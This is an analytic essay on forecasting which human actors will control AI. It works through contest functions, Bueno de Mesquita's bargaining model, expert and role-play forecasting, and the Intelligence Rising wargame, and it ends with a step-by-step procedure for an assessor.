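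Adding makes sense for resources that can replace one another, such as cash and credit. An assessor can therefore add up the resources that make up an actor's power, then multiply the total by the actor's coordination and stability.

Multiplying measures requires scales with a true zero. A factory with a management score of 4 isn't twice as well run as one with a score of 2, so an assessor can't multiply that score directly by other measures. The assessor would instead have to estimate something like the share of its resources that an actor can direct towards one aim. Errors also compound. If each of three measures is 20% too high, their product is about 73% too high.

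### A contest between a state, a company and a coalition

A product gives each actor a score, but an assessor usually wants a probability. A contest function converts one into the other. The economist Gordon Tullock used such a function in 1980 to study competition for political favours. If E is an actor's effective power, its chance of winning is

chance of winning = Eᵐ / (sum of Eᵐ for all actors)

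The exponent m determines how much an advantage in effective power raises an actor's chance of winning. If two actors have effective power of 60 and 40, the stronger one wins 60% of the time when m is 1, 69% when m is 2 and 88% when m is 5. When m is 0, each wins half the time regardless of strength. A high m suits a contest in which a small lead compounds, as it might if AI speeds up AI research. Nobody has estimated m for control of AI.

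In the invented example below, effective power is power multiplied by coordination and by the chance of lasting five years.

| | State | Company | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| Coordination | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance of surviving each year | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Chance of surviving five years | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Effective power | 57 | 25 | 28 |
| **Chance of winning, power alone** | 38% | 15% | 46% |
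| **All three measures, m = 1** | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| **All three measures, m = 2** | 70% | 13% | 17% |
| **m = 1, with possible seizure** | 63% | 11% | 25% |

The coalition ranks first on power alone, but it can direct only 30% of its resources towards a common aim, so it falls well behind the state. Good coordination improves the company's assessment, but the risk that the company won't last offsets part of that improvement.

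The last row treats the company as a nested actor, under the state's legal authority. It assumes an even chance that the state seizes the company and takes over all of its effective power, so half of the company's 23% goes to the state. A seizure might drive away the company's engineers, but even if half of the company's effective power were lost, the state's chance would still be about 62%. Ignoring that loss would be a less serious mistake than counting seizure twice, once here and once in the company's 7% yearly risk of ending.

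These numbers illustrate the method and forecast nothing. What they can show is which inputs an assessor would need to get right.

| Input | Value used | What would change the ranking at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition's coordination | 0.3 | Below 0.27 it falls behind the company; above 0.61 it overtakes the state |
| Company's yearly survival | 0.93 | Above 0.95 the company overtakes the coalition; even 1.0 would not put it ahead of the state |
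| Company's power | 40 | Above 44 the company overtakes the coalition; above 91 it overtakes the state |
| State's coordination | 0.6 | Below 0.29 the state falls behind the coalition |

The state would still rank first even with fairly large errors, but a small error in any of several inputs would swap the company and the coalition. Changing m can't alter the ranking, because it only stretches or shrinks the gaps, though it matters a lot for how likely the favourite is to win.

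Multiplying power by the chance of survival is a shortcut, since an actor either lasts five years or doesn't. A fuller calculation removes the actors that fail and lets the survivors compete for control. It gives the state 53%, the company 22% and the coalition 25%, so the shortcut introduces little error here.

The contest function has more serious limits. It treats the three as separate competitors, but if the company joined the coalition and both kept their effective power, their combined chance of winning would be 48%, nearly equal to the state's. The function also assumes that somebody wins and that the contest does no damage. *Who's Driving?* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the race to AGI, compares the competitors to passengers who fight over a steering wheel and crash the car before it gets anywhere. If the contest could end that way, the chances of winning should add up to less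 than 100%.

### Forecasting a compromise

Many disputes end in a compromise that nobody originally proposed. If regulators want 90 days to test each new AI model and developers offer 10, the law may well require 30. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has spent decades forecasting such disputes. His model assigns each stakeholder three numbers: a position on a scale of possible outcomes, a capability (how much influence it could have if it tried) and a salience (how much it cares about the issue).

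The simplest forecast from these numbers is a weighted mean:

forecast = sum of (capability × salience × position) / sum of (capability × salience)

*Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by Scholz, Calbert and Smith, reprints the data for one of Bueno de Mesquita's examples. Ten European governments disagreed about how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany had a capability of 0.16 and a salience of 80, so its weight was 12.8.

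| Preferred delay | Governments and their weights | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Germany 12.8, Netherlands 6.4, Denmark 5.0, Luxembourg 0.6 | 24.8 |
| 7 years | Greece 5.6, Belgium 3.2, Ireland 0.5 | 9.3 |
| 10 years | United Kingdom 14.4, France 9.6, Italy 9.6 | 33.6 |

The weighted mean is (4 × 24.8 + 7 × 9.3 + 10 × 33.6) / 67.7, or 7.4 years. Denmark has more weight than Belgium, despite having less capability, because it cared more than twice as much.

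An assessor could instead use the weighted median, the position with no more than half of the total weight on either side. Here it is 7 years, but if the United Kingdom's salience had been 94 instead of 90, the median would have been 10 years, while the mean would have stayed at 7.4. The median is therefore risky when stakeholders cluster at a few positions and the inputs are rough guesses.

Bueno de Mesquita's full model also simulates how the stakeholders put pressure on one another. Each one decides whether to challenge each of the others by comparing what it expects to gain from a challenge with what it expects if it does nothing, in which case the other may stay put or drift towards the middle. A target that cares a lot about the issue is more likely to resist. If the target resists, the challenger's chance of winning is its share of the total backing, including support from third parties,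 as in a contest function with m = 1. The stakeholders then move to the positions they have accepted, and the process repeats.

For the car standards, the model forecast a delay of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks went on a little longer. The governments settled on 8.83 years. Both forecasts were much closer to that result than the weighted mean was, though this is a single example that the model's creator chose to publish.

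### How accurate the model is

*A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) cites independent reports that the original model was right about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases. The figure comes from evaluations by Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. According to a Hoover Institution article, Feder has said that the agency made its test forecasts before the events happened.

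The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most of the reports don't explain how they measured accuracy. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Feder had also counted exact hits, and that the model scored about 60% on those while the analysts scored half that. This comparison is a better argument for the model than the 90% figure, because the analysts and the model started with the same information.

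Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, raised two further objections, which Bueno de Mesquita (2010) quotes and answers in *Judging Judgment*. One is that a hit rate means little without knowing the false-alarm rate and how hard the questions were, since anyone can be right 90% of the time by forecasting no rain in Phoenix. The other is that individual experts are easy to beat, often just by averaging their forecasts.

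In reply to the first objection, Bueno de Mesquita lists questions the model was used to answer, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether Italy's government would fall over wage indexing. These were clearly harder than predicting the weather in Phoenix. He also used a newer version, with data only from 1980, to predict how democratic about 100 countries would become between 1981 and 2008. Its predictions were less accurate than assuming no change for the first decade, but more accurate after 1990. He ran this test after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

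The European Union provides a tougher comparison, because researchers have recorded its members' positions, influence and salience on many issues. The newer model adds a fourth input, resolve, which is how firmly a stakeholder holds its position. It also allows stakeholders to be uncertain whether others would rather fight than compromise. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 100 when every member has equal influence.

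| Method | 9 issues with data on resolve | 162 issues without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 11.8 | 22.5 |
| Original model | 21.5 | 30.2 |
| Newer model | 8.9 | 22.8 |

The original model did worse than the weighted mean in both groups of issues. The newer one did better than the mean in the group of nine and about equally well in the group of 162. Bueno de Mesquita attributes the weak results to a lack of data on resolve, which forced him to give everyone the same value, and to the EU's cooperative habits, which don't suit a model of threats. Both explanations are reasonable, and the newer model did slightly better on issues new to the EU. But nine issues are too few to show that the extra complexity is worthwhile. Other researchers' bargaining model had an average error of 19.5 on the 162 issues.

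Outsiders also can't easily check the original model. Bueno de Mesquita has not published its code, which belongs to his former company, so Scholz and colleagues reconstructed it from his papers. They matched most of his published results for the car standards but could not reproduce an example from 1997. Their version was very sensitive to an arbitrary setting, the chance that an unchallenged stakeholder stays where it is. Its forecast also failed to settle. The median stayed at 9.9 years for four rounds, dropped to 7.4 in the next and climbed back to 9.6 two rounds later. Some of these problems may come from the reconstruction, but a user can't tell which without the original code.

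An assessor should therefore start with the weighted mean and use a more complicated model only if it has done better on similar questions. The weighted mean also helps in disputes about AI, because anyone who disagrees with the result can see which input to challenge.

### Asking experts and acting out the dispute

Formal models still need inputs that nobody can look up, such as the chance that a state seizes a company. Experts can estimate these inputs, but they are not very good at forecasting conflicts. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. More experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones.

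Averaging several forecasts helps because some of the errors cancel. Suppose the right answer is 50 and three experts say 30, 60 and 75. Their errors average about 18, but their average forecast is 55, which is off by only 5. Averaging doesn't work if they all make the same mistake, for example because they have all read the same reports.

People can also predict how a dispute will end by acting it out. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compared three ways of predicting the outcomes of eight conflicts. Game theory specialists were right 31% of the time, and students who gave their opinion were right 32% of the time. When students played the people in the conflict and interacted with one another, the outcomes matched the real ones 62% of the time. In similar tests, experts who reasoned from a structured list of comparable past conflicts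 were right about 45% of the time.

Role-playing may work because it makes people react to one another, which is hard to imagine alone. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that the design of Green's earlier tests favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-playing is probably larger. Eight conflicts are still a small sample, and role-playing was wrong 38% of the time, so its predictions need some checking.

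### What an AI wargame found

A wargame applies role-playing to a crisis that hasn't happened yet. The best-documented one on AI is Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of it between 2020 and 2024 and describe it in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Usually, four teams play the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides what AI research to fund, and it can keep either secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The teams compete to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If someone builds it, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

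Companies usually sided with their home governments, so most games became contests between an American and a Chinese bloc. In a large minority of games, the two states competed directly, which often meant taking over companies or forming partnerships with them. Full nationalisation was easier in China and partnerships were easier in the United States. These results support including seizure in the contest above, though they don't show how likely it is.

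Early versions of the game also included other kinds of actors. Those that could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had few options and rarely affected the outcome. Many NGOs may have as little influence in reality, but a short game leaves little time for the kind of slow persuasion that produced the landmine treaty.

Cooperation was difficult, and a government usually had to impose it. Teams often signed agreements to slow down and then continued their research in secret. Stealing another team's models or methods was among the most common moves. Rushed agreements near the end often broke down and led to cyberattacks or military conflict. The best results came when the teams recognised the danger early, built trust and agreed on strict verification.

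The games also give some evidence about stability. American elections often disrupted long-term plans on AI, while the teams playing China were more consistent. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI in the same final turn, which fits poorly with the contest function's assumption of a single winner.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote up the results. They completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Players came mostly from groups already interested in AI and its risks, and almost half of the games took place in Britain. The Chinese team's behaviour may therefore show what British students think China would do.

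Some results also follow from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments usually fell behind. The game was mainly meant to teach players about the risks of AI, and someone who wanted to forecast events might have designed it differently.

Events in 2026 provide a small test of the games, in which American companies and officials often clashed over autonomous weapons but then reached an agreement. OpenAI did reach a deal with the Pentagon, but Anthropic refused and was still fighting the government in court nine months later. A dispute did occur, as in the games, but it was harder to resolve. An assessor can use a wargame to find moves that a formula omits, but shouldn't turn the number of games in which something happened into a probability.

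### A procedure for an assessor

The following steps combine these methods.

1. **Name the decision and the period.** "Who will control AI?" is too vague to test. "Who will decide whether the most capable American model goes on public sale in 2028?" has an answer that people can check.

2. **List the actors and what each can do about that decision.** The lists of actors in *Advanced AI Governance* are a useful start, because they include standard-setting bodies and the media as well as states and companies. If one actor lies inside another, assign each resource to whoever would decide how to use it.

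3. **Choose units that fit the decision.** Compute may be the best unit for a question about training a model, and votes for a question about passing a law. Coordination should also refer to this decision, since a coalition that agrees on trade may be divided about AI.

4. **Give a range for each input and write down the reason for it.** In the invented example, the company's power might be anywhere from 30 to 60 and the coalition's coordination from 0.2 to 0.7. Court records, past votes and survival rates can narrow some ranges. Where there is no data, several people should make independent estimates before they discuss them.

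5. **Combine the inputs in a way that fits the question.** A contest function suits a prize that one actor will win, and a weighted mean suits a compromise. Compare the result with a simple forecast that nothing will change. If the two disagree, the assessor should be able to say what will cause the change.

6. **Test the ranking.** Try the low and high values together. With the ranges above, there are four combinations. The state comes first in the two where the coalition coordinates badly, and the coalition comes first in the other two. The company never does. A fair report would say that the company is unlikely to win unless it finds an ally, and that first place depends on how well the coalition can act together. It would not give the state a 52% chance.

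7. **Act out the most important moves.** If the result depends on whether a state would seize a company, people can play the minister, the managers and the engineers. Their choices may reveal a response that the formula doesn't include, such as the engineers leaving together.

8. **Publish the forecast and score it later.** One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and an assessor who can't beat that over many questions should stop using the method.
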